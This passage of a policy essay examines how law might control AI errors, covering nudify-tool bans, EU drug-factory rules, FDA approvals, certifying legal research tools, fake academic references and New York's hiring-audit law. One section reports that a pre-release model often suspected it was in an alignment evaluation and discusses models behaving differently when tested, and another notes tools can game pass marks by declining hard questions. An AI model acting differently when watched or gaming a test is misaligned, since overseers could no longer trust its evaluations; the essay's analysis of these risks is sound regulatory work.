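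The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added an offence of making or supplying a tool for generating such images, which carries up to three years in prison. The offence has been in force since 29 June. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the supplier made or offered the tool for that use. Suppliers have a defence if they prove they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without consent. A general image editor with weak filters would probably fall outside this offence but within the EU's second case. But under the English offence, managers who agreed to the crime can go to prison, which may deter a small company more than a fine it expects to disappear before paying.

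Both tool rules are less certain to work against freely available models. The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* reports that the non-profit AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Seven of the nine undressed a woman in an image when plainly asked to, and only 3% of all the tools AI Forensics audited moderated their output. The EU's second case could cover whoever offers such a tool, but it is less clear whether it covers the site hosting the tool. Defenders of open-source software object to covering hosts, arguing that a host does not build the tools or sell them for this purpose.

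A ban suits nudification apps because an app sold to create nude images of people without their consent has no legitimate use. Banning legal chatbots would take away something useful, since most of their answers help somebody. A legislature could borrow the EU's second case and ban only those legal chatbots for which invented citations are foreseeable and the safeguards inadequate. Invented citations are foreseeable with almost any language model, so the ban's reach would depend on which safeguards count as adequate.

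### Keeping a tool out of critical work: drug factories

A regulator can instead allow a type of AI but exclude it from the work where errors matter most. The EU has proposed this for drug manufacturing in Annex 22, a draft addition to its guidance on good manufacturing practice (GMP). According to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*, inspectors working with the European Medicines Agency developed the annex together with an international group of inspectorates.

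Under the draft, manufacturers should not use generative AI, large language models or other adaptive or probabilistic models in critical applications, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. Critical applications are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A factory could therefore use a fixed image-recognition model to look for cracked vials, but could not let a chatbot decide whether a batch is safe to sell. It could use the chatbot to draft a training manual if a qualified person took responsibility for the result. The draft thus restricts the tool itself in critical work and makes a person responsible for the output in other work.

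Permitted models also have to meet detailed requirements. *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?* lists a defined intended use, suitable performance measures, careful handling of test data, control of changes and continued monitoring. Under the draft, a model should also perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If human inspectors catch 97% of cracked vials, the software must catch at least 97% too, so the factory has to measure how well its inspectors perform.

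The final text of Annex 22 may drop the draft's exclusion of language models. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that one of the main complaints in the consultation, which closed in October 2025, was that the guidance should not categorically prohibit particular technologies. Many respondents wanted rules based on risk and intended use. EMA began to reassess the exclusion and planned a two-day workshop for the end of June 2026. Scilife, a software vendor, says EMA's inspectors aimed to send the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026. IntuitionLabs (2026) found no adopted version in August, and Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still treats the annex as a draft.

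A rule that excludes a type of model is easy to apply, because an inspector only has to ask what kind of model the factory uses. It also does not rely on a manufacturer's own estimate of a risk that nobody has measured well. But the rule would exclude even a language model that beat every permitted alternative in a fair test. One compromise would be to keep the exclusion as the default and let a manufacturer obtain an exception for one task by presenting evidence, much as Judge Kacsmaryk lets lawyers in Texas argue for a particular platform.

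### Approving a tool for a stated purpose: medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including some AI software, for particular uses. In April 2018 it allowed the sale of IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can blind people with diabetes. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had not yet been diagnosed with retinopathy, and it specified which camera to use. A clinic could refer patients based on the result without having an eye specialist read the photographs.

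Because nobody would check the software's output, evidence that it worked was needed before it was used. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) compared the software's answers with those of an expert reading centre in a trial that enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. The pass marks, fixed in advance, required the software to detect more than 85% of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true rate could have been below the pass mark.

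Much medical software needs no authorisation. Under the American 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it does not analyse medical images and is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its advice. The aim is that she does not rely primarily on that advice. This resembles aviation's choice between checking a tool's output and qualifying the tool, except that aviation requires somebody to carry out the check, while the Act requires only that the software be intended to allow one. The opportunity to review advice does not always prevent errors, since the doctors in Pakistan who scored worse with altered ChatGPT advice were free to review it.

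The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gave a single recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a medical device. Under guidance issued in January 2026, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one recommendation is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The change makes useful tools easier to sell, but it leaves more of the checking to doctors when they have no alternative to compare.

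After the FDA authorises a device, the manufacturer normally has to return to the agency before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law also lets the manufacturer ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes each change, how the manufacturer will test it and what could go wrong. For example, the maker of an eye-screening tool might plan to retrain it for a second camera and release the update once it passes the agreed tests. The maker could not use the plan to make the tool diagnose a different disease.

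*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), published in JAMA Health Forum, examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. It linked 60 of them to 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. These figures don't measure how often devices fail, because a recall may only correct a minor fault and some faults never lead to one. But the early recalls suggest that some problems could have been found before authorisation. Most AI devices are authorised because they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, a route that often requires no new trial with patients. The evidence for IDx-DR is therefore a better model for certification than the evidence behind a typical authorisation.

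### Government access before release

The newest American control on general-purpose models is much less detailed. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but argues that the government's approach amounts to a licensing system in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

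A proper licensing rule specifies which products need permission, what suppliers have to show, how long a decision can take and how to appeal. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The government may have good reason to keep its test questions secret, since suppliers could otherwise train models to pass, but it could still publish its deadlines and the grounds for refusing a model's release.

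Users learn little from such a system. If the government lets a company release a model, a law firm cannot infer that the model cites real cases, because outsiders don't know what the government tested. The firm also runs a new risk of losing a model it relies on. If it had built its research around one of the withdrawn models, it would have had to work without that model for 19 days.

### What a certificate of accuracy needs

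A certificate that a lawyer could rely on would need to specify a task, a test set, a pass mark and a rule for retesting. Each of these is hard to set for a general-purpose model.

| Part | Example for legal research | Problem with a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined task** | Find decisions of California courts on insurance disputes | People use the same model for murder appeals and recipes |
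| **Test set** | Questions from real matters, with answers that experts have agreed | The model may have seen published questions in training |
| **Pass mark** | No more than 1% of citations invented | A model can score well by declining hard questions |
| **Retesting** | A new test whenever the model, database or instructions change | The supplier may change the model without telling anyone |

Reed, Austria and colleagues observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) that regulators tend to use testing and certification for systems that carry out one activity, such as driving. General-purpose AI passes through several companies, each of which may adapt it. The original developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how people will use it, and the final user may not know those weaknesses. If a legal product adds its own database and instructions to a model, the certificate therefore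 has to cover the finished product, because certifying the model alone would reveal little about it.

The results of the best-known test of legal research products depend heavily on what the tester counts. For *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues put about 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024. The products hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. The UNC Law Library was still citing that range in June 2026, but it describes the 2024 versions and cannot show how the products perform now.

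They also counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or if its source did not support it. Liu and colleagues' 6.57% for GPT-5.1 is much lower, but it is a share of citations, not answers, and is based on a narrower definition of an error, so it does not show that a general chatbot was more accurate than a legal product. A certificate that gave only "hallucination rate: 5%" would invite the same mistaken comparison.

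One product in the 2024 tests gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, so a certificate should also state how many questions the tool answered. Otherwise a supplier could meet any pass mark by making the tool decline whenever it might be wrong. Lawyers also couldn't learn about omissions from a certificate that covered only invented citations, and omissions were still fairly common among the leading models in the Thai test.

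### How large the test has to be

Suppose a court wants to be 95% confident that a tool invents fewer than 1% of its citations. The smallest test that would show this is a check of 299 citations that finds none invented. But a tool that invents 0.5% of its citations, half the permitted rate, would pass this test only 22% of the time.

A larger test is fairer. With 2,000 citations and up to 12 errors allowed, a tool with a 1% error rate has less than a 5% chance of passing, while a tool with a 0.5% error rate passes about 79% of the time. Checking 2,000 citations by hand would take 167 hours at five minutes each, although software could do most of the searching. The test would have to be even larger if errors cluster in a few answers. If the supplier updates its product every month, the court has to pay for the test every month or decide which updates are too small to require a new one.

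Some retesting is worth the cost, because a newer model can be less accurate, as GPT-5.1 was in Liu and colleagues' tests. A certificate for the best GPT-4o model would have been badly misleading if the supplier had carried it over to GPT-5.1.

Even an unchanged tool can give different answers to the same input. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Across five runs of the same setup, 5.42% of the questions changed topic at least once. One run is therefore not enough to assess a tool, particularly if users will rely on individual answers rather than totals.

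Yorke also compared eight reasonable ways of setting up the model. Their accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but they gave conflicting answers to 24.3% of the questions. All eight would have been certified with a pass mark of 68%, even though switching from one to another would change many individual answers. Leaving out every question on which the setups disagreed raised one setup's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any of its answers. Suppliers can therefore influence their own scores if a regulator lets them choose which questions count.

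Yorke reviewed 37 British and European documents on AI in public services and found that the EU gives suppliers substantial testing duties but leaves them important choices about what to measure and what result is good enough. Leaving these choices to suppliers may be sensible where they know the task much better than the regulator. But a supplier that sets its own pass mark should at least have to publish it, with reasons, so that buyers can compare products.

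### Whether benchmarks can predict behaviour in use

A more basic objection is that no benchmark (a standard test) can guarantee what an AI model will do in new situations. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) compares AI tests with crash tests for cars. Engineers understand the physics of a collision, so they expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h to withstand one at a lower speed. Nobody has a similar theory of which features of a question cause a language model to fail. A model may also have learned shortcuts that work only on the test questions.

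Small changes in how a request is written can change a model's safety score. Stanovsky and colleagues gave 11 models 160 dangerous requests, such as requests for help with smuggling drugs. They wrote each request in 20 versions that differed in details such as punctuation and capital letters but not in meaning. For most models, the safety score varied by at least five percentage points between the best and worst versions, and for one it varied by 20 points.

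The models were small and are now old, and the test measured whether they refused dangerous requests, not whether they answered correctly. The best and worst scores among 20 versions will also differ somewhat by chance. The experiment is still good evidence that a score from one wording can mislead. It is weaker evidence against testing itself, because Stanovsky and colleagues found the problem by testing. A certifier could also test several wordings and report the worst score as well as the average.

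Stanovsky and colleagues would require human oversight of high-risk uses, with audits of real outputs, and clear warnings to users of lower-risk tools. They recognise that the human expert may approve outputs without properly checking them, and want research on how to prevent this. But the experiments on doctors show that oversight does not guarantee good results either, so a reviewer who replaces the benchmark also needs testing.

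The best reply to the objection is that no one can guarantee how people will behave either. A driving test lasts less than an hour and cannot show how someone will drive on ice ten years later, yet governments still license drivers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies this reasoning to machines. It aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Reed and colleagues say its certification scheme includes what is effectively a driving test for the vehicles. The draft of Annex 22 similarly compares software with the process it replaces.

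AI may already be more accurate than lawyers at legal research. Vals AI, which evaluates AI models, reported in its *Legal AI Report* of October 2025 that ChatGPT and three legal AI products scored between 74% and 78% on research questions, while lawyers averaged 69%. The largest legal research companies did not take part, so the results may not apply to the products that most lawyers use. They do show that a regulator who required near-perfect accuracy from the software would be demanding more than clients get from lawyers.

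Average scores don't show how widely an error spreads. A lawyer who misunderstands a rule harms her own clients, but a fault in a popular model can affect thousands of firms on the same day. On 191 questions in Yorke's experiment, all eight setups gave the same answer, which differed from the human coders' answer. The coders may have been wrong on some of these, but where the model is wrong, asking it in a different way would not reveal the error. A certificate based on human performance should therefore also limit how often a tool makes the same serious error, even if its average is better than a lawyer's.

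### When the model notices the test

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Volkswagen needed special software to make its cars behave differently in tests, but AI models can now often recognise tests without being programmed to. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by giving it a chance to break a rule.

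A model may suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently. Such suspicion also matters more for certificates that a model follows rules than for certificates that it gets facts right. A model that suspects a test can easily refrain from breaking a rule, and the tester then learns little about what it would do otherwise. Suspicion does not by itself help a model recall whether a court decision exists, though the model might search more carefully or decline more questions than it would for a paying customer.

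Making the test look more like ordinary work would help, but testers would have to keep improving the disguise as models get better at recognising tests. For legal research, a simpler option is for the supplier to keep a random sample of its answers to real customers, with their permission and with confidential details removed, and for an independent checker to look up the citations afterwards. There would be no test for the model to detect when it answered.

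## Enforcing either kind of rule

An inspector who samples answers from a supplier's AI tool and a judge who checks a lawyer's citations both look for AI errors, but their jobs have little else in common.

| What the enforcer needs | Output duty on lawyers | Tool control on suppliers of legal research tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Parties to watch** | More than a million lawyers in the United States, plus people without lawyers | Perhaps a few dozen companies |
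| **Someone to notice a breach** | The opposing side and the judge | An inspector, since each customer sees only her own answers |
| **Proof** | A citation that matches no decision | Test results, and records of what the supplier changed |
| **A penalty that hurts** | A fine, a suspension or a lost case | A large fine or removal from the market |

An output duty is easy to enforce in court because a judge reads each filing and the opposing side gains by finding mistakes in it. Few people who use AI outside court have their work checked this way. A scientific paper has reviewers but no opponent, and a rejected job applicant rarely learns how the employer's software scored her.

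### Fake references in science

Scientists are responsible for the references in their papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often those references are fake by auditing 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. Three of the collections (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) hold preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical papers.

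Zhao and colleagues' software looked up each title in two large databases and found 95.1% of them. After the researchers removed entries that were not academic works and corrected badly extracted titles, 1.54% remained unmatched, and they searched for those on Google Scholar. Some real references always fail such a search because of typing errors or obscure journals, so the researchers measured how many titles went unmatched before chatbots became common and counted only the rise above that level as hallucinated.

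By August 2025, hallucinated references made up between 0.21% of all references on bioRxiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. The estimate for the whole of 2025 is 146,932 fake references, assuming the trend up to August continued until December. The estimate is otherwise conservative because it excludes real papers cited for claims they don't make. The method cannot prove that AI caused the rise, but papers whose wording suggested more AI use also had more fake references.

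Fake references are spread thinly across many papers. The share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Solving the problem therefore requires checking a very large number of mostly sound papers, not just catching a few frauds.

Existing checks miss most of the fakes. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references got past arXiv's moderators, who do not systematically audit reference lists. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. That figure excludes papers that journals rejected, so it probably overstates the share of fakes that get past journals. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), the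 head of a company that screens papers for publishers says its tool flags about ten times as many suspect citations in submissions as in published work.

Publishers rarely act on fabricated references once a paper is out. A separate audit in The Lancet, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, found 2,810 biomedical papers with fabricated references. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*, publishers had taken no action in 98.4% of cases. Some of the papers were only weeks old at the time, but many were older.

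The two audits produced very different totals. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fake references in PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, while HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* gives the Lancet total as 4,046 from 2023 to early 2026. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) points out that the Lancet audit excluded references without a working identifier, which probably include many fakes. The Lancet audit is still more useful to an enforcer because it names papers, and an estimate of how many references are fake is not evidence against any particular author.

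It may also get harder to prove that a reference is fake. Once several papers have copied a fake reference, Google Scholar can list it as a cited work, and a hurried author or editor may take the listing as confirmation that the work exists. Zhao and colleagues' method accepts a title if several papers cite it, so it could miss the most widely copied fakes.

### What arXiv, journals and conferences now do

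Authors who post unchecked AI output on arXiv now risk a one-year suspension. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence" before suspending anyone, such as a reference to a non-existent paper or a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers. After the suspension, some authors must get their work through peer review before arXiv will accept it, typically for three papers. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, but it would not suspend a team of thousands because one member posted a bad paper.

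Conferences have been strict too. ACL, the Association for Computational Linguistics, rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference because they cited references that did not exist. Software flagged the references and experts confirmed the problem. Nobody had to prove AI use, which is also the case under Florida's rule for court filings. The authors can submit again through the normal process. EACL, the association's European chapter, goes further for 2027. One unverifiable reference can lead to rejection, and all the paper's authors may lose the right to present papers there in 2027 and 2028.

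Journals vary more. Naddaf and Quill report that Springer Nature withdraws submissions with hallucinated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the conclusions are unaffected. For published papers, two former journal editors want retraction whenever a hallucinated reference appears. Topaz told Retraction Watch that correction may be fairer when one or two fake references are incidental to the findings. That describes many of the papers, since 91% had only one or two. Retracting a sound clinical trial over one bad reference in its introduction would also deprive doctors of useful evidence.

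It is too early to tell whether the new penalties work. Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025, before arXiv announced its suspensions in May 2026. Integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

Software makes checking citations more feasible. For the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a company screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 for people to check. At five minutes each, checking the flagged citations would take 750 hours, compared with about 58,000 hours to check every citation by hand.

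### Proving that someone used AI

Rules about how much AI someone used are harder to enforce than rules against fake references, which anyone can recheck. NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, used a commercial AI-text detector to enforce a rule on AI use for its 2026 position papers. It rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, and requested evidence of substantial human work for another 123. NeurIPS had tested the detector first and was satisfied that it would not produce a significant number of false positives. But with about 970 submissions, even a 1% error rate could mean wrongly accusing up to ten sets of authors, who would have no simple way to prove their innocence.

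ICLR uses detectors more cautiously. It uses them to select papers for closer reading and acts only if a person then finds concrete evidence, such as an invented reference.

Bans on AI also invite covert use. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) describes how the International Conference on Machine Learning caught 398 reviewers using language models after they had explicitly agreed not to. The conference rejected 497 papers connected with them, about 2% of all submissions. It could impose such a serious penalty because these reviewers had their own papers under review. A court that bans chatbots can also impose serious penalties on lawyers, but neither the court nor the conference can count the people who broke the ban without leaving traces.

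### When a penalty makes checking pay

Suppose a lawyer whose time is worth $240 an hour takes two and a half hours to look up the 30 citations in her brief, which costs $600. If her tool invents 1% of its citations, 26% of unchecked briefs contain at least one fake citation. Suppose courts catch half of those briefs and impose a $3,000 penalty each time. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows what share courts catch.

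If she doesn't check, she expects to lose 0.26 × 0.5 × $3,000 = $390 per brief. The check costs $600, so she saves $210 on average by skipping it. Checking saves her money only if the penalty exceeds $600 ÷ (0.26 × 0.5), or about $4,600. This assumes that her check finds every fake. If it finds 80% of them, the penalty has to exceed about $5,900.

| Change to the example | Expected loss per unchecked brief, with a $3,000 penalty | Penalty above which checking pays |
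|---|---|---|
| No change | $390 | $4,600 |
| Courts catch only 10% of faulty briefs | $78 | $23,000 |
| Courts run software on every filing and catch 95% | $741 | $2,400 |
| Software cuts the lawyer's cost of checking to $30 | $390 | $230 |
| A better tool leaves fakes in only 6% of unchecked briefs | $90 | $20,000 |

She could lose more than the fine. If getting caught also cost her $10,000 in lost clients, her expected loss would rise to $1,690 and she would check. A suspension that cost her $15,000 in fees would also be enough to make her check, even if courts suspended only one in five of the lawyers they caught, because it would raise her expected loss to $780.

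The threat of embarrassment deters people less if they have little reputation to lose. Zhao and colleagues found that when an arXiv paper had hallucinated references, its last-named author had published 62% fewer earlier papers than the last-named authors on comparable papers. Suspension would probably deter these researchers more than embarrassment would. Raising a fine beyond what someone can pay doesn't deter them any further.

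A $600 check is worthwhile only if the average faulty brief does more than about $2,300 of harm with the original tool, or $10,000 with the better one, so the last row of the table does not mean that courts should raise penalties whenever tools improve.

On this calculation, deterrence is much harder in published science. If only 1.6% of faulty papers had consequences and the other inputs stayed the same, the penalty would have to exceed $144,000. Journals cannot impose a penalty that large, but they can run inexpensive software checks on every submission, and authors can use the same software before they submit.

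All this assumes that people consider the risk. Many lawyers who file fake citations probably never did, and automatic checks at filing would help them more than a higher fine would.

### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a test of the tool but makes the user responsible for that test. Mayuga (2025), who heads the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, describes the law as barring employers from using an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The city put these duties on employers partly because it has no power over software companies based elsewhere.

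The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the *impact ratio* is 35 ÷ 50 = 0.7. American discrimination law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for the audits as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants among 391 employers. Most of the employers came from a list of those that had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample is weak evidence about employers such as restaurants or small shops.

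These numbers may not reflect mass disobedience. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers with the same software can have different duties. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their use, and outsiders cannot see which employers are exempt.

An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. *Null Compliance* is named after this problem. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York jobs because of the law. The law had changed that company's behaviour, but an outsider could not distinguish it from a company that ignored the law.

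Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue for much more. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that level and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The published audits therefore probably make the tools on the market look better than they are.

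The State Comptroller, New York's public auditor, later examined how the city enforced the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

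The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first point is weak, because when a law makes breaches hard to tell from exemptions, there will be little evidence of either. The department agreed to handle complaints better and consult technical experts more often, but declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. *Null Compliance* had concluded that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt report that the department can enforce the law proactively but rarely does.

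All 32 companies in the department's review had published something, so employers could avoid scrutiny by publishing nothing. The city could reverse this incentive by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a short statement each year, either attaching an audit or declaring that it uses no tool that scores or ranks applicants. Failing to file would then itself be a breach. Companies that use no such tools would have to spend some time on the statement, but it would cost much less than an audit.

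### Inspecting a few suppliers

A state or national regulator could demand test results and customer lists from the companies that sell hiring software, instead of visiting hundreds of employers. It could also order a supplier to make one correction that reaches all its customers, as Tesla's recall reached nearly every car. Employers would still need some duties, because a tool can produce different results with different groups of applicants.

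The regulator would need staff who can tell a good test from a bad one. New York's department could have asked the city's technology office for help but mostly didn't. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, found that practitioners in companies also often lack the expertise, training and organisational support to do this work well. A regulator offering public salaries will probably find it harder than companies do to hire trained people. It could use outside testers instead, but if suppliers choose and pay them, it risks repeating New Zealand's experience with private building certifiers.

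A few suppliers are easier to inspect than many, but they can also agree more easily on how to oppose a rule. Each has a lot to gain from a weaker rule, while the benefits of a stricter one are spread over thousands of customers who may not know that anyone is debating it. Business groups have already intervened on Tesla's side in the Autopilot appeal. Users can also lobby, and lawyers were among those who objected to the Fifth Circuit's proposed certificate, but rejected job applicants have no equivalent of a bar association to represent them.

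The strongest penalty against a supplier is to take its product off the market, which also punishes customers who did nothing wrong. A regulator may hesitate to ban a research tool that thousands of law firms use every day. Smaller penalties, such as fines that rise until the supplier fixes a fault, are easier to impose and so probably more credible.

### Downloadable and foreign tools

A regulator can inspect a supplier only if it can find the supplier and has power over it. When a company sells access to a model on its own servers, the regulator can order the company to change the model or stop selling access. If users have downloaded the model, a recall would depend on each of them choosing to install the correction.

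Foreign suppliers are hard to regulate even when users don't download the tool. A regulator can fine a company that has offices or paying customers in its territory, but the operator of a small website abroad may ignore a fine or reopen the site under another name. Blocking the site helps somewhat, but determined users can get around the block.

A small number of people using uninspected tools can do a lot of damage. Suppose lawyers file 20,000 unchecked AI-drafted briefs, 19,000 written with licensed tools that invent 0.2% of citations and 1,000 with an unlicensed tool that invents 14.9%, the rate for the worst model in the Thai study. About 1,100 of the briefs written with licensed tools would contain a fake citation, as would about 990 of the others, so the 5% of briefs written with the unlicensed tool would make up nearly half of the faulty ones.

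The mix of users is invented, and lawyers might avoid a tool that bad, but the example shows why filings would still need checking if tools were licensed. A court that checks citations will find the fake ones whether they came from a licensed product, a foreign website or a model on the lawyer's own computer. This works only when the output reaches someone who checks it. A person who downloads a model to make a fake nude of a colleague from a photo may never show the result to anyone who would report it.

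### Binding a gatekeeper

If neither the user nor the supplier is easy to reach, the law can sometimes bind somebody between them. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asks when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they did not commit but might have prevented, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud. He argues that this makes sense under four conditions:

1. The misconduct is serious, and workable penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter it.
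2. The gatekeeper lacks enough reason of its own to step in.
3. The gatekeeper can and will stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else he could go.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Scientific journals come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Authors rarely face consequences after publication, and many journals earn a fee for each paper they publish, which gives them less reason to reject papers. Software makes detection affordable. The third condition is the least well met, because an author can take a rejected paper to a journal that doesn't check. A duty on one publisher would move some fake references to other publishers. A duty on the databases that index journals would be harder to avoid, since most authors want their papers to appear there.

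Websites that host downloadable models meet the third condition less well. They can remove a model built to undress people, but users may already have copies or find another host. Testing every uploaded model would also be expensive. Requiring sites to remove a model after a credible report costs less and still makes the tool harder for casual users to find. For nudification sites that charge money, payment companies may be better gatekeepers, because a site that cannot take payments has much less reason to operate.

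Court filing systems satisfy the third condition best, because every brief must go through the court, which could check all its citations at that point.

Penalties on gatekeepers can make them too cautious. Naddaf, Quill and their colleagues at Nature checked the 100 publications that software had rated most suspicious and found that 65 had at least one invalid reference, but in 22 the suspect references were genuine. The other 13 were unclear, and some of those cited regional journals in languages other than English. A journal that had to pay for every fake reference it published might reject papers that cite those journals. A safer rule would require journals to screen references and ask authors about the doubtful ones, and would penalise only journals that skip these steps.

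## Finding who is left uncovered and dividing duties between users and suppliers

A journal that screens references protects readers who would never look them up. Most people who rely on AI have nobody to screen its output for them, so anyone drafting a rule has to look for the harms the rule would miss. One way is to ask, for each harm, whether any user can check the output, wants to and is legally required to.

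| User | Able to check? | Willing? | Obliged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lawyer filing a brief** | Yes, for citations | Usually, if a penalty is likely | Yes |
| **Person without a lawyer filing a brief** | Often not | Usually, if they know chatbots invent cases | Yes, in many courts |
| **Tenant following a chatbot's advice at home** | Often not | Usually, if they know it may be wrong | No |
| **Someone making a fake nude of a colleague** | Yes | No, the image is what they wanted | The duty would be pointless |
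| **Company whose AI agent acts without review** | Only after the agent has acted | Sometimes | Often |
| **Office relying on thousands of AI summaries** | One at a time, which hides patterns | Usually | Rarely |

The remedy often depends on which condition is missing. A heavier fine won't help someone who is willing to check but can't, so the law has to make checking easier or improve the tool. Someone who could check but doesn't care needs a penalty, or a tool that refuses the request. A new legal duty helps only when the user already has the means to perform it.

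### People without lawyers

People representing themselves are the largest group in Charlotin's American data. Pfefferkorn counted 160 cases involving them up to October 2025, or 58% of the total, and 114 involving lawyers. Their share was almost the same a year later.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that, across about 2.8 million federal civil filings, the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 11.33% before generative AI became widespread to 16.94% afterwards. The timing alone does not prove that chatbots caused the rise, but in the types of case where the rise was especially large, about 13.9% of the complaints not written on standard forms showed signs of AI drafting.

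That percentage is uncertain, because AI detectors work poorly on legal writing. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a detector that flagged from 10% to 98% of the same California complaints, depending on its settings.

Whether people without lawyers have a duty to verify their citations depends on the wording of the rule. Demir notes that the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify their citations, while Texas has proposed a rule for everyone who signs a filing. The Texas rule would cover people without lawyers, but it would not give them a legal database. Liu and colleagues cite courts that found such people often don't know AI can invent cases.

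Judges have mostly been lenient with people who represent themselves and submit filings containing AI errors. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that New York judges were not imposing large fines on these litigants. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* counted at least 24 such litigants nationwide who had paid a financial penalty since mid-2023. Leniency is fair to someone who had no means of checking for errors, but the other side still has to pay its lawyers to answer the filing.

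One insurer has tried to recover such costs from the supplier by suing OpenAI for practising law without a licence. It alleged that ChatGPT had persuaded a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had already settled. New York legislators are considering a bill that would ban AI tools from giving legal advice and let people sue the companies that own them.

A ban would protect the insurer better than it would protect most people without lawyers. Many of them can't afford a lawyer, so without a chatbot they may get no advice. A narrower rule could require any product sold to the public for legal help to look up each case before citing it, and courts could run the same check on filings they receive. Neither measure would catch bad advice that never reaches a court, so the supplier would have to test the advice itself to catch it.

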